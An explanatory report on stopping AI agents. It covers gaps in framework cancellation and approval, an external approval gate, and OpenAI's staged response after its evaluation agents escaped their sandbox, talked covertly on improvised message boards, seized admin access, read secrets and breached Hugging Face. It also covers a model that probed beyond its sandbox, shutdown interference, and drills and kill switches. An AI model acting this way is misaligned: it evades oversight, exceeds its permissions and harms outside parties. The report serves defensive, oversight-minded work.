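Khan looked for both patterns in τ-bench, an independent benchmark of retail and airline customer service. GPT-4o and Claude took 431 turns that used tools, and 71 of these included an action that would need approval. None of the 71 also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o took 52 of the 71 turns and combined two or more consequential actions in 9 of them, while Claude never did. On these tasks, the models mostly gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time.

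This habit may depend on the task. Khan wrote five more tasks that called for two independent consequential actions, such as deploying software and notifying colleagues, and GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Many tasks need at least two actions, including 45 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 15 of its 50 airline tasks. The failure is probably rare in ordinary customer service but could be routine for an agent that must do something and announce it.

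Public bug reports provide little evidence about the main failure. Khan found 13 reports of direct failures of these controls that other people had filed about LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six involved repeated work on resume, and two involved runs that continued after a cancellation. The other five concerned parallel approval requests, but none of them described an action happening while someone was deciding. People may not notice when this happens, because the clerk gets no notice that the e-mail went out before her decision. Khan treats the 13 as a minimum and doesn't use them to estimate a rate.

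### Whether the frameworks break a promise

Khan says the frameworks violate a contract, but he infers most of that contract from names and documentation. LangChain says that interrupts "pause graph execution at specific points" and that LangGraph then waits indefinitely for someone to resume it. The graph is the whole workflow, so a developer could reasonably conclude that an interrupt stops everything.

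Developers disagree about whether an interrupt in one branch should stop the others. MSJavaScript wanted the other branches to keep working. In *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, another user, gui, asked how to stop a parallel branch immediately when a safety check failed. The answer was that an interrupt never cancels other branches, because LangGraph's code deliberately exempts it from the rule that a failing branch cancels the rest. An ordinary error does cancel them, but doesn't undo the work they have already done. These are forum answers, not official statements, but they suggest that the behavior is a design choice and that no single default would suit everyone.

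Khan also accepts that branches shouldn't generally block one another. He says he expects only that an irreversible action with an approval request attached should wait for the person. LangGraph did well by that standard in his random workflows, where all 363 actions that depended on the approval waited for it. The criticism of cancellation is stronger, because if a framework reports that it has cancelled a run and the run then pays someone, the report is misleading on almost any reading.

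The shop can therefore reduce the risk without new software. It can put an approval request directly before every consequential action, including the e-mail, and allow side effects in a task only after its approval. It can also limit the agent to one tool call per turn, as τ-bench's own agent does, though this slows the agent. None of these steps stops a blocking payment tool after a cancellation.

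### A gate outside the framework

Khan's own remedy is SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the framework. Before a tool performs a side effect, it must send SoundGate the name of the run, a key that identifies the action, and a note of whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action for this run, refuse the repeat.
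3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

This prevents a payment from going through after a cancellation. The blocking tool may keep running, but when it requests permission to pay, SoundGate denies the request. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place and rejected every action, none of the actions took effect.

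SoundGate, though, holds individual actions rather than the whole run. If the shop hasn't marked the e-mail as needing approval, SoundGate releases it while the refund waits, just as LangGraph would. The shop still has to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval.

The key must also stay the same when the framework repeats a task, as "refund:1234" does because it is based on the order number. If the framework generates a new identifier each time, SoundGate doesn't recognize the repeat and the customer gets two refunds. If two different refunds share a key, SoundGate refuses the second. Khan says that mistakes with keys fail safely, but this is true only of the shared key. Even with correct keys, if the tool crashes after SoundGate releases a refund but before the payment goes out, SoundGate will refuse the retry, and the customer gets nothing until someone notices.

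SoundGate can't recall a payment it has already released, so undoing one requires a compensating action. If SoundGate goes down, tools must not act, which stops all refunds. Khan considers this the right tradeoff for irreversible actions. A refund would stay on hold forever if the clerk never answered, so he tested a timer that rejects the refund after a deadline.

#### Complete mediation and cost

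All of this depends on complete mediation, meaning that every side effect has to go through SoundGate. Developers do this by wrapping each tool, and any tool they forget to wrap can bypass SoundGate. Khan supplies a program that searches code for unwrapped tools, but it misses some, including tools inside third-party libraries.

A stronger method is to have the operating system block the tool's process from connecting to anything except SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it's used, which is much easier to notice. Khan tested this on Linux with the five Python frameworks, using harmless local actions. A real refund tool confined this way couldn't reach the payment provider either, so a program outside the confinement would have to send the approved payment. Tools that act by writing files or passing messages to other programs on the same machine need further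 operating-system rules.

In 20 τ-bench retail conversations, SoundGate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write (an action that changes a record). A typical conversation took about 38 seconds. All 20 writes were legitimate and SoundGate let them through, but the sample is small. In a separate test, saving each decision to disk before replying, so that SoundGate remembers it after a crash, took roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. The wrapper is 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript. As Khan says, the main work for an established company is finding every tool that needs one.

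#### What the verification covers

Khan checked SoundGate's decision rules using formal verification, which means proving properties of software mathematically or checking every state it can reach. He proved for a model of those rules that SoundGate never releases a rejected action, an action from a cancelled run, or the same action twice, and that it holds actions that need approval. An exhaustive search of about 75 million states, covering requests that arrive in any order, found no violations. Randomized testing and model checking each exposed a real defect, which he then fixed.

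The proofs apply to the model. To check that the running program matches it, Khan gave both the same 12 million random operations and found no differences. He also exhaustively checked a few small cases of simultaneous requests on the real code. This is good testing, but it doesn't prove that the program and the model match. The verification also doesn't cover the wrappers, the operating system, the network connection or the person giving approval. Most importantly, it doesn't establish complete mediation. If the shop forgets to wrap its store-credit tool, the agent can give away credit even though every theorem holds.

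### The weight of the evidence, and changes since July

*Stop Means Stop* has one author, who wrote most of the tasks, chose the standard and built the remedy. He has made his code and logs available to reviewers. The basic framework tests are simple enough for others to repeat, and their results are probably the most reliable part of the study. The frequency estimates are weaker because they depend on his tasks and on a few models. He tested one release of each framework and checked a second only for LangGraph.

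Khan argues that a rare failure is worth fixing because a single irreversible mistake can do serious damage, while the gate adds almost no overhead when an agent acts one step at a time. That argument is persuasive for an agent that moves large sums, but a shop whose agent issues $20 refunds might reasonably settle for placing its approval requests carefully.

No maintainer of the six frameworks appears to have replied publicly to the study, though some repairs began before it came out. LangGraph's maintainers closed three bugs in the routing of parallel approval requests in January 2026 and merged a partial fix for repeated tasks, but their request for a more general solution was still open as of July.

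*Airlock* (2026), a November paper on containing groups of agents, examined a later release of CrewAI than Khan did and reports that it can run a check before a tool acts. Developers could build an approval step on this check, although some errors in it let the action proceed. CrewAI's human review still comes after the action, and the framework has no command to stop or cancel a run. *Airlock* also reports that replaying a CrewAI run from a checkpoint re-runs every later task, which is relevant to the one guarantee Khan couldn't test in CrewAI.

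The same paper shows that better frameworks alone wouldn't make cancellation reliable, because agents increasingly hand work to outside services. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, a service that receives a cancellation is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The A2A protocol, which lets agents assign tasks to one another, doesn't guarantee that a cancellation will succeed, and an operator who wants to stop everything has to cancel each task separately.

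Another November paper, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), sets a broader standard for a stop. Once the software accepts a stop command, no tool may start, no new request may go to the model, and any helper agents must stop. The software must also withdraw every open approval request, a requirement that Khan's four guarantees don't mention. Otherwise, a clerk can click "Allow" on a request still on her screen and set off the refund after someone has stopped the agent.

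*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends testing a stop at each phase of a run, including while the model is writing, while a tool is running, during the wait before a retry, and while an approval request is open. The last test needs about thirty repetitions, because the failure may occur only when the stop and the clerk's answer arrive at almost the same moment.

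## Escalating responses: what OpenAI did before and after the Hugging Face breach

Even a reliable stop command depends on someone deciding to use it. On June 27, 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in the evaluation those agents came from. The on-call staff investigated and advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Over the next three months, OpenAI used most of the available kinds of intervention, from revoking credentials to shutting down a whole family of models.

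Most of what is known about this response comes from OpenAI's August 26 technical report. The security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, and Hugging Face's investigation matched the report on important points, including the stolen credentials. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organization, examined the models' behavior. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided still comes largely from the company.

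The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for a smaller share.

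### The response step by step

| Date (2026) | What staff knew | Response and class | What it stopped | What kept running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None reported | Nothing | Training and evaluation |
| June 27 | Agents were scanning the internal network and using the package service to exchange messages and move around | None | Nothing | The evaluation |
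| July 5–6 | Agents had taken administrator control of the package service | Restriction (revoked credentials, blocked routes) and a rebuild of the service | The known ways in | The models, with cyber evaluations back on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Nothing about the agents' new internet access or the breach | None by OpenAI; Hugging Face contained the breach on its side | The activity on Hugging Face's systems | The evaluation |
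| July 19–20 | Unusual account activity came from the evaluation and was linked to Hugging Face | Halt, with tighter sandboxing | ExploitGym and most outside connections | Some other work with the same models |
| July 23–29 | The research model had driven most of the activity | Suspension of the model and its relatives | Their training and use | One overlooked version, until July 29 |

### The decision on June 27

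The staff on call didn't know that agents had gained administrator control of the package service the day before. OpenAI found evidence of this only on July 5. It's unclear whether the staff knew what another team had seen in May. OpenAI hasn't explained the staff's advice. One likely reason for it is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a scan of the network can look like the assigned work.

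Some of what the responders knew at the time was alarming. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another, but the responders had found them sharing a message board and using the package service to get further into the network. The sandbox had failed, whatever the agents were trying to do. A pause would have delayed a test, and staff could have lifted it within hours. Staff could also have taken the milder step of revoking the agents' shared credential, as OpenAI did eight days later. Either step seems proportionate to what the responders knew that day.

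It's less clear that a pause would have prevented the breach. OpenAI's cyber evaluations stopped briefly in early July, but the breach still followed. A pause on June 27 would probably have helped only if staff had used it to find out what the agents already controlled.

OpenAI has been slightly inconsistent about how much blame to accept. Its technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published the same day, says they "should have", which is the fairer wording.

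### Why the July repair didn't hold

Heavy use by the agents made the package service unavailable late on July 4. While restoring it, responders discovered the compromise. They took the service offline, preserved its storage for investigators, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. A rebuilt version came online early on July 6. Around midday, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, UTC, agents got past the network restrictions again by a different route.

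The repair closed the routes that staff had found, but the agents could still reach a service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI did not remove that service from the research containers until July 20. Removing it earlier would have slowed research that needed software packages, but it would have blocked both known and unknown routes through the service.

Rebuilding the service worked like a state rollback and, as a side effect, erased the agents' messages, but it didn't change the models. The agents that set up a new message board on July 8 ran on a model OpenAI had trained while the old board was open. OpenAI found that such unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also points out that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting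 their environment. An earlier version of the model might therefore have behaved better on the rebuilt service, though this is only a guess.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident weren't aware of the message board or of its significance. But responders had identified it on June 27, and another team had seen an agent using it a month before that. This information didn't reach the people in charge when the evaluations restarted.

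### From the breach to the halt

OpenAI did nothing to stop the intrusion between July 11 and 13 because it didn't know about it. OpenAI acknowledged in its first disclosure that Hugging Face's staff and AI agents detected the activity and stopped it on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the incident on July 16. The next day, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only about a week after the event.

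Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, and agents kept attacking OpenAI's internal network. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. A faster stop command wouldn't have helped during those hours, because nobody had issued one yet.

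Halting the agents left much to clean up. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, shut down six programs the agents had started, and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Responders also found Hugging Face credentials among preserved files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them. This contact connected the two investigations. OpenAI then blocked the evaluation from running, moved research containers into small virtual machines, and at first blocked all their outbound access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training that day and later let some workloads resume under tighter rules.

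OpenAI has since adopted a rule that gives responders to the most severe alerts 30 minutes from being paged to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A pause half an hour after the July 19 alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the secrets. But the rule might not have applied, because that alert concerned only odd account activity with no known connection to a breach. OpenAI is also building tools that can halt evaluations of a given type across the company, and tools that end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

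OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. One reason to discount this claim is that OpenAI improved its detection of these behaviors after studying this incident, so the monitor is partly being tested on the case it was tuned for. Another is that an alert doesn't stop anything by itself, as the events of June 27 showed.

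### Shutting down the model

By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked its weights. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model and its derivatives. On July 29, it found and shut down another, little-used version. A developer can suspend only the copies it knows about, so it needs a current list of its models and where they run before an incident starts.

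OpenAI moved the weights into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began re-encrypting the weights under new keys. Keeping the weights lets OpenAI reverse the suspension and lets investigators study the model, but someone could steal them, which is a good reason to change the keys.

### The August pause

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the pause to the breach and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety rules.

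Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. On August 26, OpenAI said it was still gathering evidence of alignment before proceeding, and it restarted the run on August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

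OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. Before the breach, it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its strongest models and on their largest training runs, so its monitoring of models' written reasoning did not cover the ExploitGym evaluations. It now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a further layer, in which classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every step and refer anything suspicious to more powerful automated reviewers.

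This monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers, according to an OpenAI estimate in 刘's *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). The same article reports that online commenters asked what evidence outsiders could see that the repairs were adequate. Some suspected that a laboratory might use a safety pause to excuse a disappointing training run. There's no evidence that OpenAI did so, but an outsider would struggle to tell if it had. The standard was also changing, because OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

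### How the September pause ended

OpenAI had already cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training and given them an "offline world" of saved web pages to use. On September 20, a model in training exploited a configuration error to escape this environment and reach a chatbot on the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Early reports, including Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, connected the pause to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites, because OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing those cases. OpenAI later attributed it to the September 20 escape.

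OpenAI ended the pause on October 1, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models, but it did not publish its explanation, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, until October 23. When it announced the pause, the company had said it would not restart until it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It also expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

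Before the restart, OpenAI tested its defenses, repaired the flaws it found, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. For the tests, it assigned teams of agents to break out of the research environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that these agents found flaws in almost every service that still had some outside connection, such as those for logging and authentication. They also escaped virtual machines and found ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks.

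OpenAI says it fixed what it found and that the agents discovered no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This modest standard allows routes that are difficult to use and easy ones that a monitor would notice, so the safety of the restart depends on the monitors working and on someone acting on what they detect.

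Outside confirmation is limited. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

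The restriction on internet access outlasted the pause. OpenAI will keep training its most advanced models offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't said what those safeguards would look like. Without a stated test, outsiders couldn't easily object if OpenAI lifted the restriction for commercial reasons or kept it long after it stopped being useful.

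Offline training makes research harder, though perhaps less so than its critics expected. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), had argued that cutting AI data centers off from the internet would practically require moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this burden for a company acting alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said in September that thousands of researchers build and change training environments that need many different resources. OpenAI chose a narrower measure than the one Adler described, cutting off the models but keeping its researchers connected. This is less disruptive, but OpenAI's red-teaming agents found most of the flaws in internet isolation in the connections that remain.

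### Holding back work that hasn't started

A developer can also delay a model before anyone depends on it. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. In November, the company confirmed that it had delayed the model to have more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17.

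Withholding a release inconveniences fewer people than suspending a deployed model, because no customer has built anything on the unreleased model yet. But it does little about harm from models used inside the company. The research model behind the Hugging Face breach, for example, was never meant for release.

Anthropic delayed a model at an earlier stage. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he denied any incident had caused the delay and said Anthropic wanted a higher standard of safety before training its next flagship. Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to areas such as security and monitoring. It will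 extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders can follow this pause more easily than OpenAI's because Anthropic announced a minimum length and a review date, although Anthropic still decides what counts as enough progress.

### Restoring access in stages

Staff can end a pause with a staged restoration, in which they give back access in steps and each step depends on how the last one went. For example, the online shop could let its refund agent resume with refunds under $20, then raise the limit after a week without errors.

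OpenAI took similar steps with a model that can work toward one goal for a long time. OpenAI reported in July that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. In one case, it tried to log in to other running machines. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out first. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, then resumed limited internal use with added monitoring. It made the first controls deliberately strict and later adjusted them to cause fewer unnecessary problems. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after the model returned.

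This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. A few weeks of limited use may not include the conditions that cause trouble, and OpenAI could count only the circumventions it detected. The good record under the strict controls also may not carry over to the looser ones.

After its misconfigured evaluations led to intrusions, Anthropic first halted external cyber tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its August post on alignment and security. External tests could resume only under new rules on sandbox checks and live monitoring, which apply even to models that have never misbehaved. InfoCom reports that by October Anthropic had also begun limiting its newest models' access to the open internet, two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy.

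Anthropic's method is better at finding badly configured sandboxes, while OpenAI's is better at showing how a particular model behaves once it is free to act. The two work well together because a model can pass weeks of observation in a good sandbox and still cause harm in a badly configured one.

OpenAI restarted the evaluations on July 7 after its staff had blocked the routes they knew about, but without the monitors of written reasoning that it now requires. Agents had reached the internet again by just after midnight on July 8. If OpenAI had restarted a few agents first and watched their network traffic closely for a day or two, it might have discovered the new route before the agents reached Hugging Face.

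## Halting safely: automated vehicles and stand-down drills for agents

After OpenAI's halt on July 19, its staff still had to clean up accounts and programs the agents had left behind. Someone has to specify what condition a system should end up in, because an order to stop doesn't do so. The EU's rule on halting "in a safe state" reflects this need. For the refund agent, a safe state would be one in which every payment sent has been recorded. Engineers of factory machines and driverless cars have dealt with this problem for much longer than agent developers have.

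### Three ways to stop a machine

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories. According to Schneider Electric, they differ in what happens to the power supply of the actuators, the motors and other parts that move a machine. The standard doesn't cover software agents, but each category has a rough equivalent for them.

| Category | Machine | Equivalent for the refund agent |
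|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | Revoke the agent's keys and kill its program at once |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, then power goes off | Start no new refunds, finish or withdraw the current one, update the records, then revoke the keys and end the program |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, and power stays on | Wind down in the same way, but leave the program and its keys active |

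A category 0 stop is the simplest kind and the least predictable. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as possible, so a robot arm can leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path until it stops moving.

A manual from the motor manufacturer JVL says an emergency stop must override every other function and be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. Category 2 must not be used to shut down a machine in the event of danger, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*. This is probably because a category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so the machine can start moving again. A paused agent with working keys poses a similar risk, so a pause shouldn't serve as its emergency stop.

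A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to a machine's motors. The closest equivalent for the agent is revoking its key to the payment account. A refund can still go through after the key is revoked, just as it can after a run is cancelled. Stop latency is the time between the order to stop and the last side effect.

A category 1 stop needs working controls. The shop shouldn't trust a misbehaving agent to wind itself down, so the harness should do it, and the keys should stop working after perhaps ten seconds even if the wind-down isn't finished. Ten seconds of tidying up is probably worthwhile if the agent is issuing wrong refunds averaging $40. Category 0 is the better choice if it is breaking into another company's servers.

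The US standard NFPA 79 uses the same categories and requires a reset to the initial state after a category 0 stop, according to Control Design. The shop's equivalent would be to check its order records against the provider's before anyone restarts the agent.

### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car can't simply switch off in the middle of a highway, so its designers plan for a "minimal risk condition", the state the car should reach when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) warns that, despite the name, the risk doesn't have to be the lowest available.

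Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a graduated scheme for reaching this condition, described in an investigation report it released after a serious crash (Cruise, 2024). A car with a harmless fault finished its shift. If a safety system had a fault that the car could tolerate, the car completed its trip under stricter limits and went in for repair. More serious faults made it pull over, or slow down gradually while avoiding places such as intersections. If the car lost its main driving functions entirely, it braked in its own lane.

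A car needs working steering and sensors to reach a good stopping place, so the most serious faults left it in the worst places. Similarly, a crashed software harness can't finish recording a refund, so the shop needs a separate plan for that case, such as a program on another machine that looks for payments without matching records.

### Cruise: a car that moved again

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at about 19 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again with her trapped underneath and dragged her roughly 20 feet.

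The car was following its stopping rule. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), after a collision the software either kept the car still or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case the software wrongly detected a side impact and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the rule allowed it to stop, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge.

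Pulling over is a sensible default after a minor bump, since a car standing in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance. But the software could move the car to a better stopping place without first confirming that it was safe to move. Exponent, the engineering firm that analyzed the crash for Cruise, identified no hardware or software failure. The car mostly behaved as designed, but the design was inadequate for this situation.

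Remote staff could not have prevented the second movement, because they connected when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move, since it had just lost track of a pedestrian it had probably hit. The movement ended only because the trapped woman caused the wheels to turn at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault. Even then, the car took about three seconds to stop. Without the fault response, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

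The woman suffered severe injuries, and the AI Incident Database records a settlement of $8 million to $12 million. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. Two days later, Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet. It then recalled the collision software on 950 vehicles. Cruise developed an update that would have kept the car stationary in the same crash.

Cruise estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. The estimate relied on simulations and past driving data, and it's hard to check because Cruise's cars had driven only about five million miles in total. The update corrects how the software responds to this kind of collision. Koopman's requirement for human permission would also cover collisions that nobody has simulated, though it would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic while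 it waited for an answer.

Cruise was also slow to establish that the car had moved again after its first stop. Shortly after midnight, its communications staff, who didn't know about the second movement, drafted a statement that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer reported the second movement to colleagues. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later accused the company of failing to disclose it, and gave this as a reason for suspending the permit.

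### Waymo: cars that waited too long

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had nearly the opposite problem with its robotaxis on December 20, 2025. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally request a confirmation check before proceeding.

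According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and those waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

Asking for help works well when problems arise one at a time. Suppose staff can answer 60 requests a minute and the cars send 90. The queue grows by 30 requests a minute, so a car that asks after ten minutes has 300 requests ahead of it and waits five minutes. A power cut makes such a backlog likely because every car in the area needs help at once. A bad software update could cause the same problem at the online shop by making every agent refer every refund to one clerk.

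As the outage continued and officials urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service in the area. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. This was a category 1 stop for a whole fleet, and it left the cars in a much better state than waiting in an intersection.

Waymo then began updating the software across its fleet, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also reports. The cars now receive more information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

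Fewer requests should mean shorter queues, but the cars will also make some decisions alone that they would previously have sent for confirmation. Waymo gives no figures for how many cars stalled or how often the checks had prevented a mistake, so outsiders can't tell whether the change makes the cars safer overall. Waymo could also have the cars clear the intersection before they wait for an answer, which would make a slow answer less harmful.

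Cruise's update makes a car more likely to stay where it is, while Waymo's makes a car more likely to keep going. Both changes are reasonable responses to the incidents that prompted them. A single default, such as "when in doubt, stop", will sometimes cause harm, so designers have to choose the end state to suit the system's surroundings when it stops.

### Stand-down drills

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked outside systems. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that in three such cases, including the AI Security Institute's test, nobody was watching the agents in real time, and that it isn't clear an observer could have stopped them.

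In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a test called a stand-down drill. An organization orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer access any systems, because an agent's agreement to stop matters little if it can still use its tools. The agents have to pass while working as a team, and they should get no system access until the organization is sure they will stop.

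The Hugging Face breach is the main reason for testing agents together. Homeland Security News Wire cites METR's finding that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Stopping one of those agents in a test would have shown little about whether the others would continue its work.

The online shop could run a drill as follows:

1. Give several refund agents and their helpers a copy of the order records and a dummy payment service, since they may not use the real ones yet.
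2. Order them to stop at an awkward moment, such as when one agent is waiting for a payment and another is handing over part of its queue.
3. Try every key the agents held. Each one must fail, while a clerk's key must still work, to confirm that the service is running.
4. Check the logs of the payment service, the e-mail system and the order database. No new action by the agents may appear after a set deadline, such as five seconds.
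5. Search for remaining programs, scheduled jobs, helper agents and requests to the model.
6. Wait an hour and repeat the last three steps.
7. Compare the payments with the order records.

The wait in step 6 would catch a system that stops and then starts again, as the Cruise car did. Step 7 goes beyond the two criteria in the proposal. Without it, the agents could pass the drill even if they left dozens of customers with refunds that the shop had paid but not recorded. The logs from step 4 also give the stop latency, which the shop can compare with how much damage an agent could do in that time.

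Australia's technical standard for government AI has a requirement similar to the search in step 5. When agencies retire an AI system, the country's Digital Transformation Agency requires them to shut down individual agents securely and to decommission or repurpose the computing resources the system used, including shared ones.

A few successful drills don't establish that a stop is reliable. If the stop failed one time in ten, the shop would still have about a 4 percent chance of passing 30 drills in a row. Ruling out a 1 percent failure rate with similar confidence would take roughly 300 consecutive successes. The dummy systems may also differ from the real ones, so the shop should repeat a smaller drill after it connects the agents to the real systems and whenever it gives them a new tool.

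Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, occasionally even when instructed to allow it, as Logan Kelly of the software vendor Waxell describes. The drill should therefore test controls that work without the agent's cooperation.

### The parts of a commercial kill switch

The security company CrowdStrike sells a kill switch that divides a halt into separate parts. According to DQ Channels, an authorized administrator can use it to do three things:

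- **End the run.** CrowdStrike's software stops the agent at a gateway. Termination on the endpoint, meaning the laptop or server where the agent runs, is "planned next".
- **Prevent a relaunch.** A policy blocks the agent from starting again on a chosen machine or group of machines.
- **Cut the network.** The agent loses access to the company's network.

The lack of endpoint termination matters because a gateway can presumably stop only what passes through it. An agent deleting files on a laptop might continue until its program ended. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* relays the company's claim that a defender can terminate an agent "where it runs", which is hard to reconcile with endpoint termination still being planned. A buyer should run a drill to test whether the product can do this.

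The other two parts also have gaps. A block on one group of machines doesn't prevent a relaunch on a machine outside that group. Cutting an agent off from the company's network may not affect a copy that runs in an outside cloud and holds a valid key to the payment account. None of the three parts revokes keys, so the shop would need to do that itself. The product also resembles a category 0 stop, because none of its parts finishes or records an interrupted refund.

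The switch is useful only if someone knows which agent to stop. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that identifying the right agent in time is harder than stopping it. The same CrowdStrike platform helps by keeping an inventory of the agents on a company's Windows and Mac computers, including ones that employees installed without permission. That information is necessary, but it doesn't show which of 50 refund agents is sending money to the wrong people. The switch also records each action in an audit trail, which would help investigators afterward.

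### Whether interruptions teach an agent to avoid them

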